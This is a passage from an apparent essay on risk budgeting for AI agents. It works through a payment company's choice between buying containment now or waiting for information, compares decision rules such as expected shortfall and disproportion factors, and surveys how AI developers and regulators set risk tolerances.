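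Suppose the payment company will use its agent for five years and has bought no extra protection. It can pay $12 million once for an isolated environment that halves its fraud losses and has no resale value. The tail index is equally likely to be 1.1, in which case the environment saves $4.4 million a year, or 1.5, in which case it saves $1.2 million a year. Buying now brings an average net gain of $2 million over the five years. If the company waits a year and learns the true index, it can buy only if the index is 1.1. The average net gain is then $2.8 million, even though the company goes without the environment for the first year.

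More generally, waiting is worthwhile when

(chance of avoiding a bad purchase) × (money saved by avoiding it) > protection lost while waiting

In the example, the company has a 50 percent chance of avoiding a purchase that would lose $6 million, which is worth $3 million on average. In the other half of cases, it gives up a year's savings of $4.4 million, which costs $2.2 million on average. If other companies had already pooled enough data to settle the question, the company could decide immediately and gain $5 million on average.

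The argument for waiting rests on a doubtful assumption that the company will learn the tail index within a year. The company should wait only if the chance of learning it in that time is above 71 percent. Measuring a tail index takes hundreds of large losses, so one company is very unlikely to learn it in a year. The argument also matters less for monitoring hours and other spending that the company can adjust later. For these, the risk-neutral budget is still $1 million, since buying some protection now does not prevent the company from changing the amount.

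The same reasoning can favor delaying deployment of the agent. Suppose the agent would save $4 million a year in wages. With the best containment budget, containment and expected fraud losses together cost $2.1 million a year if the index is 1.5 and $4.9 million if it is 1.1. The company would therefore be better off without the agent if the index is 1.1. The table shows the average gain over five years if the company learns the index after the first year.

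| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw the agent | $2.2m |
| Wait a year, then deploy only if the index is 1.5 | $3.8m |
| Deploy now and withdraw the agent if the index is 1.1 | $4.1m |

Waiting is better than deploying an agent if the deployment can't be reversed, but not if it can. A company that keeps the staff and software to pay suppliers by hand therefore has less reason to delay giving that work to an agent. However, withdrawing a system doesn't help with some losses. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and withdrawing an agent doesn't help a company that the loss has already bankrupted.

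Waiting is also useful only if it produces information. If the company can learn about fraud only by using the agent, it will learn nothing by waiting a year. A small trial with a low payment limit may be better than either choice, although the company will learn little from it about losses far above the limit.

The cost of delay is easy to exaggerate. When a safety measure only postpones production, HSE counts the interest on the delayed income plus some operating costs, but not the income itself. This method may underestimate the cost for a developer that could lose customers to rivals.

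A company that uses options reasoning to postpone containment also needs to apply it to deployment, because postponing containment is safe only while the agent has little access. The payment company could postpone the $12 million environment and limit the agent to small payments until it knew more.

### What each rule leaves to judgment

The next table compares the budgets for true tail indices of 1.5, 1.25 and 1.1. The last column shows a stricter version of each rule at an index of 1.25.

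| Rule | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $0.5m | $1.0m | $2.0m | – |
| 5% charge on value at risk | $0.9m | $1.5m | $2.4m | $1.9m (10% charge) |
| 5% charge on expected shortfall | $1.5m | $2.9m | $5.7m | $4.3m (10% charge) |
| Losses above $100m once in 1,000 years | $0.6m | $2.6m | $4.8m | $34.8m (once in 10,000 years) |
| Disproportion factor of 3 | $1.7m | $2.5m | $4.1m | $5.3m (factor of 10) |
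| Worst index from 1.1 to 1.5 | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m | $3.1m (range down to 1.05) |

The maxmin budget is the same in every column only because the company chose the range in advance. Under the other rules, the budget still depends heavily on the tail index, and the ceiling is the most sensitive to it. A company therefore has to estimate the tail whichever rule it uses.

A skeptic might say that the rules only hide the decision inside a parameter. On the payment agent's curve, a budget of $2.9 million follows from a 5 percent charge on expected shortfall, a disproportion factor of 3.9, a ceiling of one in 1,100 years, or a worst plausible index just above 1.05. A manager who wanted to spend that amount could pick any of the four rules and work backward to the parameter that justifies it.

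But the risk-neutral rule contains the same kind of choice, with a disproportion factor of 1 and no charge for bad years. People rarely notice because using the rule doesn't look like a choice. Stating the parameter also makes some mistakes visible. If a company applies a factor of 3 to its payment agent but refuses a cheap measure that would pass at a factor of 2 for its customer-service agent, someone can ask why. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that a company that sets its risk threshold in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

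The parameters also require different kinds of knowledge. A finance department can estimate what capital costs, and statisticians can say which tail indices fit the data. Neither can determine how often a company may risk a disaster that harms other people, because that depends on what those people will accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set such limits. A company can reasonably set its own limits for losses that fall only on its owners.

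The objection is strongest when the same people choose the parameter and pay for the result. A board could reduce this problem by setting the parameter before anyone calculates a budget, recording the reason for it, and requiring the same approval to change it as to exceed it.

### What AI developers and regulators have adopted

Leading AI developers mostly don't use these rules. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers usually decide what risk is acceptable through capability thresholds, which show that a model could cause harm but not how likely the harm is. Some frameworks refer to costs and benefits. Meta pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic weighs risks against benefits when it sets deployment standards, but neither states a disproportion factor. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions.

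Many developers also judge marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, which may be the developer's own last model or a competitor's. Such a baseline rises with every release, so total risk can gradually exceed a ceiling even if each increase looks negligible. For example, ten upgrades that each add a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of disaster together add one in 500, twice what a one-in-1,000 ceiling would allow in total.

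Governments have asked for risk limits without specifying numbers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define those thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model systemic risks and explain why they went ahead with a release. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare these risk models with tolerance levels set in advance, but they leave the levels to policymakers.

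Value at risk and expected shortfall still seem to be research proposals for AI. Perrier, for example, recommends using them to compare a warehouse and delivery operation with and without AI. Developers' most visible adjustment has been delay, as in Anthropic's six-week pause, but the company announced the pause without publishing an estimate of the value of waiting.
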